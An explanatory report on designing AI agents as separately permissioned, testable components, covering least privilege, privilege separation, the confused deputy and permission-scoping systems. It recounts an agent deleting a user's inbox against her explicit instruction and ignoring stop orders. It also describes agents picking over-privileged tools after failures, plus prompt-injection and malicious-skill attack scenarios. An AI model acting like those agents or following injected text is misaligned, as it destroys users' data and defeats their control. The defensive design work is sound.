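# Building AI agents from separate components that can be tested, tracked, reviewed and limited

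## What an agent is made of and why one would divide it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can choose and carry out actions through tools, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. Developers can build one as a single general system with many tools and broad credentials, or from components that each have one stated job, their own permissions and a defined interface to the rest. The component approach comes from computer security, where engineers have split programs this way for decades. It is meant to let people test, track, review and limit each part of the agent.

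In February 2026 an agent began deleting the personal inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that users run on their own computers and connect to their mail, calendar and other accounts. The same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening Yue sent three orders to stop, but the agent went on issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Goldman put the loss at the entire inbox; one command in Yue's screenshot targets everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list.

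Yue blamed compaction, the compression of older text when a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, fills up. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explained that a large inbox fills that window and that compression loses detail. Yue believed that her instruction was lost this way. Futurism's *Safety Last* reported that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said it did, but this is weak evidence because her question put the instruction back in front of the model. Whether or not Yue was right, an instruction is text that the model reads, and it changes what the model is likely to do but not what the surrounding software will carry out.

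After the accident the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, which survives compaction, but the rule is still only text there. Tom's Hardware reported that people who responded to Yue also told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" command. None of the messages in her screenshot consisted of that word alone. A mail credential without the right to delete would have blocked the deletions regardless of what was in the model's context. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general claim that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never received. This protection works as long as the agent has no access to another credential that opens the same mailbox, and an agent that can run commands on its owner's computer may have access to many credentials.

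### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with an event, which can be a message from the user, a call from another service or a scheduled trigger. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which traces how OpenClaw-style agents run, describes a gateway that first filters out events from anyone not allowed to talk to the agent. Next the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, builds a list of messages. The list typically holds standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and notes from memory, which is whatever the agent keeps in files or a database between sessions.

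The model reads the list and generates text, which may include a tool call, such as a request to search the inbox for twenty messages. The scaffold recognises the call and runs it with a credential, such as a password or an access key. The mail server, which is the system acted on, checks the credential and returns the messages. The scaffold adds them to the list and runs the model again, repeating the process until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

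So the model never accesses the mailbox itself. It outputs text, which the scaffold either turns into an operation or rejects. Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer, separate from the model's internal inference, that turns model outputs into constrained actions. Dividing an agent means dividing this layer and what it connects to: which text each call to the model receives, which tools the model can request in that call, and which credentials the scaffold attaches. It does not divide the model's knowledge or reasoning. Several components can use the same model through separate calls, and they then all share its weaknesses.

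The choice of tool matters as much as the choice of credential. Yue's agent worked through a command line, where a search and a mass deletion both reach the scaffold as commands to execute. A typed call instead names one operation and its arguments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a service can authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and record the request. It also warns that valid arguments can still be wrong, so a well-formed request to delete message 4,012 may name a message the user wanted to keep.

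Credentials differ in whose authority they carry. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity. If the agent logs in to a mail server with its user's password, the server's records may not show whether the user or the agent deleted a message.

The word "capability" has three meanings in discussions of AI agents. It can mean an ability, something a model is skilled enough to do whether or not anyone allows it. It can also mean a permission, an operation on a resource that the surrounding system will let a component carry out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses roughly this sense when it calls on developers to scope an agent's capabilities to its current task, which limits what the agent may do but leaves the model's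 skills intact. In computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use a particular object. This report calls that ticket a capability token and uses "ability" and "permission" for the other two senses. Yue's agent had both the ability and the permission to delete mail, and she could remove only the permission.

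### Four rules from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for computers shared by many people, because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Four of the principles apply to agents almost unchanged.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. For example, an agent that suggests which emails to delete gets permission to read mail but not to delete it. The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it also leaves reviewers fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

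Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so an agent's two-hundredth deletion gets the same check as its first. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed, so an agent cannot use a newly installed tool until someone grants it access. The argument for this is that people quickly notice an error in a list of permissions, because it tends to block something legitimate, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for years.

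Separation of privilege requires two separate parties to authorize an action. For example, a payment leaves the account only if the agent requests it and a person confirms it, so no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to send the money.

Least privilege is the hardest of these to keep with agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents' flexibility, which makes them useful but tempts developers to grant a wide set of tools and credentials at the start. There is also an argument that agents make least privilege easier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* observes that companies settled for assigning permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a new set of permissions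 each time.

### Privilege separation and the confused deputy

Privilege separation splits a program into a part that holds special privileges and a part that does not, and exposes only the unprivileged part to outsiders. Despite its name, it is a different idea from the two-key rule. The standard example is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. In the older design, each incoming connection got a process that kept superuser rights, meaning control of the whole machine, until the connection closed. A programming error in the code that parsed network data could give a stranger those rights.

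*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the repair, in which an unprivileged process handles all network traffic. Before login, this process has no access to the file system. When it needs something privileged, it sends a request to a second process, the monitor, which checks the request against a table of what is allowed at that stage of the login. If the table doesn't allow the request, the monitor shuts down. The interface reveals as little as possible. For instance, the unprivileged process can ask for a digital signature but never receives the private key used to make it.

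After the split, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of new programming errors would yield no extra privilege, which assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known flaws in OpenSSH and in a compression library it used is better evidence. They found that the split would have contained each flaw, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. The change touched about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, added roughly 3,000 new ones and had no significant effect on login time. An attacker who took over the unprivileged process could still send the monitor malformed requests, open local network connections or try to exhaust the machine's resources, and an attacker who had already logged in kept that user's ordinary rights.

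*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the scheme directly to agents. The model runs in the unprivileged process, and a separate engine validates and executes what it proposes. The analogy is good but has a limit. OpenSSH's monitor answers a short list of request types, and for most of them the state of the login determines whether the request is proper. Sending email is always a permitted type of request for an email agent, but whether a particular email should go to a particular address depends on what the user wanted.

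*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong there. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned its name gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

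The access check ran and gave the correct answer, so complete mediation alone would not have helped. In Hardy's view, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using. Programming the compiler to reject certain file names would have meant revising it for every new sensitive file. Hardy instead proposed that the user hand the compiler a capability token that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

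An agent that reads mail is a deputy of this kind, since it holds its user's authority and takes in text from strangers. If a message says to forward last month's invoices to some address and the agent does so, the mail server accepts the agent's valid credential and sends them. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Fokou explains that this is possible because the model processes the developer's instructions and the stranger's text through the same mechanism, with no built-in line between instructions and data. Prompt injection is worse than Hardy's case because an injected instruction can change which steps the agent takes, whereas the Tymshare user could supply only a file name to a program whose steps were fixed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds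 that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, and that no single call reveals this combination. Keeping the three apart is a reason to divide an agent even when each of its tools looks harmless, and some designs do it by having a model that can call no tools read the untrusted content.

### What the design has to withstand

Harm can begin with a mistake, as in Yue's inbox, and mistakes accumulate over long tasks. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, as saying that a system that is 95% accurate at each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, such a system gets all twenty steps right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A mistaken agent may also get round a refusal while trying to finish the job, even without planning to. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce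 Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that privilege labels on tools often delayed an agent's move to a more powerful tool but did not prevent it, particularly after another tool had failed.

An outsider can also manipulate the agent by prompt injection or by planting false notes in its memory. Attacks differ from mistakes because an attacker can study the defences and try again with different wording.

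The model may also act on aims that nobody authorised. The nearest older equivalent is Saltzer and Schroeder's "breach of trust", in which an insider abuses a legitimate position. Fokou designs for this case, assuming nothing about the model's training or alignment and allowing that the agent may try to read, alter or disable the software that checks it. Such a model is already inside the loop, so it doesn't need to get anything past the scaffold, and it has knowledge of its tools and many turns in which to use them.

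The permission check does not depend on why the model made a request, so it blocks all three when the agent lacks the permission and none of them when the agent has it. Dividing the agent helps by limiting each component to a few permissions, but it can do little about harm that those permissions allow.

Dividing an agent into components lets testers answer some questions without depending on the model's behaviour. Yue used an agent on a small inbox for weeks, but this could not reveal a fault that appeared only in a large one. To find out whether a component can delete mail, however, a tester can send the deletion request straight to the scaffold and see whether it goes through, regardless of the inbox's size. Fokou tested his system this way, bypassing the model and submitting 280 hostile test cases as tool calls.

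Each interface between components is a place to record who asked for what, which helps with tracking and review. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives authorisations the unit of accountability. A component with its own identity can be such a unit, but a general agent using its owner's password cannot. People also demand accountability for non-technical reasons. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported that the researcher Kate Crawford discussed Yue's case at Mobile World Congress in March 2026 and complained of companies that blame the algorithm for a failure. Dividing an agent also lets reviewers concentrate their effort, as Provos and colleagues could when only a third of the code needed intensive auditing.

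Limits on an agent can block legitimate actions as well as attacks, and two measures track these effects. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that the controls refuse. A scaffold that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and a false denial rate of 100%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reporting false denials alongside attacks prevented, delay and the burden on users. In its default configuration, Fokou's system blocked 98.9% of the attacks, an attack success rate of about 1.1%, with no false positives. Fokou was testing his own software, however, and a false denial rate of zero is informative only to the extent that the test covered a variety of legitimate work.

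## Listing what the agent can do and grouping it into components

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this month's invoices in her company's shared folder and email them to accounting. Colleagues and outside suppliers can add files to the folder. She runs the assistant on a general agent platform, which gives it her logins for the file drive and the mailbox, a shell (a tool that runs any command), a web browser signed in to her accounts, and a memory file. The job needs only a small part of this, so the first step in dividing the assistant into components is to find out what the rest lets it do.

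### Listing and marking the operations

The inventory should list operations on resources, such as "delete a file in the shared folder", whichever tool performs them. A list of tools is a poor starting point because one tool can cover many operations. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that several search tools do the same thing, while a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can both read proposed changes and commit new code.

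The designer can list the actions of a tool with a few typed calls from its documentation. A stored credential takes more work because the designer has to list everything the receiving system will accept from its holder. The assistant's mail tool may offer only "search" and "send", but the mailbox login behind it also allows deleting messages and setting up automatic forwarding. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions there are authorised.

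A browser lets an agent do anything a person could do by clicking and typing, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. For the assistant, that includes acting on every site where the user is signed in. Nobody can list every shell command, so it is more practical to list what the shell's account can reach: directories, network addresses and the files where other tools keep their credentials.

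The inventory also goes out of date. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, notes that the protocol gives the agent's side no way to check that a tool hasn't changed since someone authorised it. A designer who uses outside tools has to pin their versions or repeat the inventory when the tools change.

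The designer then marks each operation with the answers to five questions:

- Does it only read, or does it change something?
- If it changes something, can someone reverse the change?
- Does it touch private data?
- Does it bring in untrusted content?
- Does it communicate outward?

Most of these match risk factors in IMDA's framework. IMDA counts access to external systems twice, because an agent can leak data to them and because their content can carry prompt injections. Separate marks for these two risks are better here, since an operation can create one without the other.

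Some marks are easy to get wrong. Opening a web page can send data as well as read it, because the address the agent requests can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Reversibility depends on what happens before anyone notices a problem. IMDA describes how a company called Dayos scored each type of IT support ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos puts access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible, but revoking access does not undo what someone copied in the meantime.

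Khoo and colleagues build a full governance procedure around an inventory of this kind. Their Agentic Risk & Capability framework, from the Responsible AI team at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, covers an agent's components, design and capabilities. In this framework, components are the parts of a single agent: its model, instructions, tools and memory. Design refers to how agents are connected, what access each one has and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can carry out on its own, such as running code or making payments, along with abilities such as planning.

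For each of these elements, developers ask how it could fail and what harm would follow. They score each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and apply controls to those that reach the organisation's thresholds. In a worked example, a hypothetical research assistant had 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reached the thresholds and led to 17 controls. A hypothetical app-building agent had 48, of which 25 reached the thresholds, partly because its company had set a lower one. The number of risks that reach the thresholds therefore depends on how cautious the organisation is as well as how dangerous the agent is. The framework also traces each risk to one element. It treats risks that arise from two capabilities interacting as a common kind of residual risk (risk that remains after the controls), but in data theft by prompt injection that interaction is the main risk.

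### Dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Suppose a supplier uploads a PDF to the shared folder, and hidden text in the PDF tells the assistant to email the supplier the payroll file. The attack works only if the PDF reaches the model, the assistant can read the payroll file and the email goes out. The designer can prevent the theft by removing any one of these conditions, so reviewers have to assess the file tool and the mail tool together.

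A single tool can also contain the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP connector, which could read public issues that an attacker might have written, open private repositories and publish their contents through a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A tool's operations may therefore need to be split between groups. Harmless pieces of information can also become private data when combined. *MCP-38* uses the example of a name, a location and a schedule from separate sources, so a group of operations may need the private-data mark even if none of its members does.

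Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. He observes that vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outward channel, but that they cannot do this for a combination a user assembled. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) adds that non-technical users may not realise that switching on another tool exposes them further.

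Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent and validate what it does. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant can accept mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run the assistant in a test environment without real data (removing B), or restrict it to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has approved (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

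The main difference between the two rules is that Meta's Rule of Two includes the phrase "changes state". The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* when he welcomed Meta's rule. A hidden instruction to delete the shared folder needs no outward channel, so only the Rule of Two covers it.

Willison, posting as simonw in an online discussion of his article, later objected that Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it took untrusted input and could change state but had no access to private data. Such an agent could still do damage, for example by posting an attacker's fraudulent link on a public forum. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against other dangers, including agents' mistakes and excessive privileges. For instance, keeping strangers' mail away from Yue's agent would not by itself have prevented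 the deletions.

### Grouping the invoice assistant

The table gives the assistant's inventory. "None" means that no component gets the operation.

| Operation | Reached through | Effect | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files in the shared folder | Drive login | Reads | Yes | Yes, uploaders choose the names | No | Finder |
| Read one file's contents | Drive login | Reads | Yes | Yes | No | Reader |
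| Email selected files to accounting | Drive and mailbox logins | Changes, irreversible | Yes | Attached but unread | Yes, one address | Sender |
| Email any address | Mailbox login | Changes, irreversible | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Read the mailbox | Mailbox login | Reads | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Delete mail or set up forwarding | Mailbox login | Changes, partly reversible | Yes | No | Yes, by forwarding | None |
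| Edit or delete files | Drive login | Changes, reversible if the drive keeps old versions | Yes | No | No | None |
| Share a file by link | Drive login | Changes, but nobody can recall copies | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Open a web page | Browser | Reads | No | Yes | Yes, in the address | None |
| Act on signed-in sites | Browser | Changes, often irreversible | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Run any command | Shell | Anything its account can do | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
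| Save notes between sessions | Memory file | Changes, reversible | Yes | Yes, if notes quote files | No | None |

The designer assigns only three of the twelve operations to components, and leaving out the other nine probably does more for safety than dividing up the three. The Finder is ordinary code that returns the identifiers of recently added files. The Reader uses a model to examine one file at a time and returns a few fixed fields, such as whether the file is an invoice and its date. The Sender, also ordinary code, takes the identifiers of the selected files, attaches the files without reading them and emails them to an address the designer has fixed.

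In Meta's terms, the Reader has A and B but not C. The Sender has B and C, and contains no model that could follow instructions in a file. The assistant as a whole still has all three properties, so the grouping works only if what the Reader passes to the Sender is too limited to carry instructions. Even then, a hostile file can cause the Reader to classify it as an invoice, and a fraudulent invoice would reach accounting.

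### What a component's contract contains

Once the operations are in groups, the designer writes down what each component promises to the others. The Sender's contract could look like this:

| Part | The Sender's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Email the selected invoices to accounting |
| Inputs | A month and a list of 1 to 100 file identifiers from the shared folder |
| Outputs | A message identifier, or an error code from a fixed list |
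| Side effects | One email with attachments, which nobody can recall; no change to the drive |
| Credentials | Its own mail identity, able to send only to accounting; read access to the shared folder |
| Failure behaviour | Send nothing if any identifier is invalid; after a timeout, check whether the email went out before trying again |
| Owner | A named engineer who approves changes and answers alerts |

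The types determine what can cross the boundary. A list of file identifiers leaves little room for hidden instructions, whereas a free-text field called "notes" would let them through. To handle failures, *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends setting an error rate at which callers stop waiting and a fallback for each degraded state. Operators should also be able to switch off one faulty tool while the rest of the agent keeps running. Each fallback needs its own line in the contract, because one that used the full mailbox login would restore the operations the designer had removed.

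Someone has to own the checks as well as the code. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined who asks the user before an MCP tool does something destructive. The server that provides the tool can send the user a question through the host, the program that runs the agent. By default, several hosts, including Cline and LibreChat, neither pass on such questions nor ask their own before a call. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its confirmation by default because its developer expects the host to ask. If that server were connected to one of those hosts, both on default settings, a destructive call would run without the user being asked, and each side's developers might think the other side had handled the confirmation.

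### Four ways to divide

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against the "everything agent", which has broad permissions, many tools and loosely defined responsibilities. It recommends building agents like microservices, the small separate services that make up many large web applications. Each agent would have a narrow responsibility, isolated permissions, a clear interface and an identity distinct from the user's. IMDA gives similar advice to people who deploy OpenClaw, the platform Yue used. Microsoft offers no measurements to support its recommendation. The analogy is also imperfect because microservices usually exchange structured data, while agents often send each other prose that the receiving model may treat as instructions.

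Where the designer draws the boundaries between components also matters. AWS divides an agent into compute, memory, reasoning, orchestration and tool integration, which helps keep a crash in one component from spreading. But if the tool layer holds both the drive login and the mailbox login, it still has everything an attacker needs to steal a file.

In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and calls a model only where a step needs one. This suits the invoice assistant, which always finds, reads and sends in that order. People can see every possible path in the code before it runs. But a fixed workflow is inflexible. If a supplier uploads only a link to an invoice, the workflow can't follow the link unless its code already includes that step.

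An orchestrator with sub-agents handles more varied requests. The orchestrator is a model that decides which specialised agent to call, and each agent can have its own tools and permissions. IMDA warns that agents in such systems often share context, memory and intermediate results, so private data can reach a less secure agent. *MCP-38* also lists the danger that a compromised agent puts malicious text into the shared context for the others to read. IMDA adds that testing each agent alone cannot predict everything the agents will do together.

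With MCP, the designer divides the agent into tool servers, each of which can run as a separate program with its own credentials. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that the agent's software gets a list of tools from each server, and that the tool descriptions become part of the input the model uses to choose its actions. A malicious server can therefore influence the model before the model calls any of its tools. Using separate servers also doesn't keep data apart when one agent connects to several of them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* notes that such an agent bridges network boundaries. The designer therefore has to apply the Rule of Two to the whole set of servers that one model can use.

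A packaged skill is a folder containing a description, instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the description to decide whether the skill is relevant, and if it is, loads the instructions and then runs any scripts. Packaging a procedure this way makes it easy to reuse but does not create a security boundary, because the instructions are added to the model's context and the scripts run with the agent's permissions unless something else limits them.

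*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) proposes a stricter package called Skillware, with typed inputs, fixed code and tests that run without a model. Irreversible actions run only if the call includes the value "confirmed: true". As described, the model appears to supply that value, so something else has to stop it from doing so without asking anyone. Peilivanidis also reports that small models with Skillware outperformed much larger models without it, but he developed the system himself, and the comparison changes both the model and the tools.

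A system can combine these methods. For example, the invoice workflow could call an MCP server for the drive, as long as the server offered only the two reading operations in the table.

### Skills that do more than the task needs

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often published skills do more than the user asked. One skill, "deep-work", is described as tracking work sessions locally and charting them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history to transmit.

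Wu and colleagues call a sensitive action over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. For example, uploading a report can be legitimate if the user asks to share it but excessive if she asks for a local summary. A skill can therefore fail this test even if it declares everything it does.

SkillScope converts a skill's instructions and scripts into a single graph of actions and the dependencies between them. A model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones for testing. SkillScope then generates user requests that should lead to a doubtful action. For each request, it runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once intact and once with the action removed or disabled. A model judges from these runs whether the request authorised the action and whether the task needed it.

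Of 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, 6,590, or about 9.6%, had at least one confirmed over-privileged action. In 5,092 of these, the cause was in the instructions alone, so a reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed more than three quarters of the cases. Models made these judgements, but when people checked 300 of the flagged skills, they confirmed about 94% of the findings after weighting. On a separate set of 200 skills labelled by people, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. The full process, including repairs, used about 47,000 tokens per skill, and a marketplace could run it once for each new version.

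SkillScope also rewrites skills so that an excessive action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this reduced the cases where such actions ran from 472 to 54. Some of the remaining failures happened because the agent missed the new restriction among the surrounding text. Much of the repair is itself an instruction the model has to read, so it has the same weakness as Yue's order to wait for her approval.

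### Two ways the grouping fails

Suppose the Reader has trouble with scanned PDFs, and a developer gives it a shell to run a conversion program. The shell can also send a file to any address the machine can reach. If the Sender runs under the same account, the shell may be able to read the Sender's mail credential. The Reader now has all three of Meta's properties, although the component diagram hasn't changed. The developer should instead add one operation that converts a given file and does nothing else. A coding agent must be able to run arbitrary commands, so its designer has to limit what those commands can reach. Meta similarly limits a web research agent by running its browser in a sandbox without any saved logins.

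Components can also be too small. A designer could split the Reader into five parts that fetch a file, convert it, classify it, find the date and check the total. A run with 40 files would then make 200 calls instead of 40. If each call succeeded 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, the chance of a run without any failure would fall from about 96% (0.999^40) to 82% (0.999^200). Each part would also need a contract and an owner, and developers short of time might give all five the same credential. The split would not separate a dangerous combination, because all five parts handle the same private, untrusted file and none sends anything outward. A boundary is worth adding where the operations on either side have different marks or need different credentials.

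## Giving each component only the permissions it needs

Suppose a programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. She signs in with a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub credential, and gives it the broad "repo" scope. This gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and lets it use them in every repository she can access. The summary needs only two read-only tools in one repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses this example to show how far an assistant's permissions can exceed what its task needs. An attacker who plants an instruction in one of the issues can try to use all of those permissions.

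A fine-grained token that can only read that repository would keep the attacker out of her private code. But her next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern another repository. Organisations rarely update permissions as work changes. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

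### Five levels of permission

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which a designer can narrow what an agent may do. For the issue summary, they could look like this:

| Level | What it limits | For the issue summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | One tool that lists issues and one that reads an issue |
| Invocation | Whether the current step may call a visible tool | No more calls once the assistant starts writing the summary |
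| Arguments | The object, recipient, path or amount in a call | This repository only |
| Data | How much of the result returns to the model | Titles and text, without the reporters' email addresses |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that translates an issue gets its text and no access to GitHub |

Limiting the tools' arguments matters just as much as removing 38 tools. Even with only the two reading tools, the assistant could read issues in her private repositories if it could fill in any repository name.

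Hiding a tool protects the user only if the scaffold also rejects calls to it, because a model can produce the name of a tool that nobody showed it. The scaffold's limits also don't change what the credential allows. If the token still opens every repository, a model can bypass all five levels by using a shell that can read the token. It is therefore best to narrow the credential as far as the service allows, and to use the scaffold for limits that the credential can't express. There are usually some limits that it can't. For example, OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, describes permissions with scopes such as "email.send", which don't specify the recipient or the task.

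### Fixed, task-scoped and just-in-time grants

With a fixed grant, the owner chooses the permissions once and the component keeps them. This suits the invoice assistant's Sender, which does the same job every month. Reviewers can also examine the grant before the component runs. But a general agent's fixed grant has to cover every task anyone might give it, which is why the programmer has 40 tools.

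With a task-scoped grant, software works out the permissions from the user's request and withdraws them when the task ends. PAuth, one such system, splits the request into parts and derives the permissions each part needs. *Authorization Architectures* warns that the split can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more permissions than the user intended. It is therefore safer to derive the permissions before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written.

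Even an honest request may not contain enough information to determine which permissions an agent needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's request requires, and they acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. The programmer who wants her build fixed doesn't know whether the fault is in her own code or in a library in another repository. Permissions computed from her request could exclude the library when the fault is there, or include it when the fault is in her own code.

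With just-in-time elevation, the system decides whether to grant more permission only when the agent proposes an action that needs it. The agent needs a credential to make that request, and *Authorization Architectures* recommends an initial identity that only proves which process is asking. The issuing system grants permission to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. Just-in-time elevation matches permissions to the work more closely than a task-scoped grant does, but a person or an automated system has to decide each request, and people who receive many requests tend to approve them.

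Expiry times help, but they don't depend on when the task ends. GitHub can issue app tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If the summary takes two minutes, the token still works for another 58. A build fix that takes 70 minutes loses access before it finishes. *Authorization Architectures* therefore lists other events that should trigger revocation, including the end of the task, the removal of a tool and a change of model.

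### Leaving the choice to the model

An agent given both weak and powerful tools may use a powerful one even when a weak one is enough, so relying on the model to choose well is not a substitute for limiting its permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, and used it to test eleven models for this behavior. Each of its 544 scenarios has one task and six tools, three of them ordinary and three with more privilege than the task needs. Human reviewers discarded scenarios in which an ordinary tool was insufficient, so a model never had a good reason to use a more powerful one. Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, according to the summary in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

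The benchmark measures how often models choose the powerful tool immediately and how often they switch to it too soon. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran all 544 scenarios. In its main setting, the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a personnel system being down for maintenance, but a second call would have succeeded. Rates from a test like this depend on how often tools fail, so they may overstate the problem for an agent with reliable tools, but temporary failures are common in real systems.

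The same study added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. These labels delayed the move to a more powerful tool but didn't prevent it, so a designer shouldn't rely on the model to avoid such tools.

### Three systems that narrow permissions

Progent (2025) enforces rules outside the model. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Software checks every call against the rules while the agent runs, and a rule can allow the call, deny it or specify an alternative. For the issue summary, one rule could allow the issue-reading tool when the repository argument matches the named repository, and another could deny all other calls. Progent can also change its rules during a task. It narrows them automatically but needs approval to expand them, which is sensible because a mistaken expansion may give an attacker a new tool, while a mistaken narrowing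 just blocks some work. Ji and colleagues object that most systems of this type, including Progent, focus on simple prompt injection and often examine single interactions, which leaves out long conversations and teams of agents.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents risk-aware causal gating, a method that controls which tools the model can see at each step. The method requires every tool to have a contract listing the facts that must hold before the tool runs, the facts it establishes, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. Sending an email, for example, requires the fact "recipient_confirmed".

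At each step, software searches for the most efficient sequence of tools from the current state to the goal, and shows the model only the next tool in it. If that tool is risky and lacks authorisation, the software withholds it and shows a tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that requests the user's confirmation. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the software blocks the action and requests outside help.

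Each tool has a penalty of 1 + λ × risk, where the risk is 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for irreversible or external actions. The operator sets λ higher to make the agent more cautious. At the default of λ = 2, an irreversible action has a penalty of 9, so the search will select a route of up to eight read-only steps over it.

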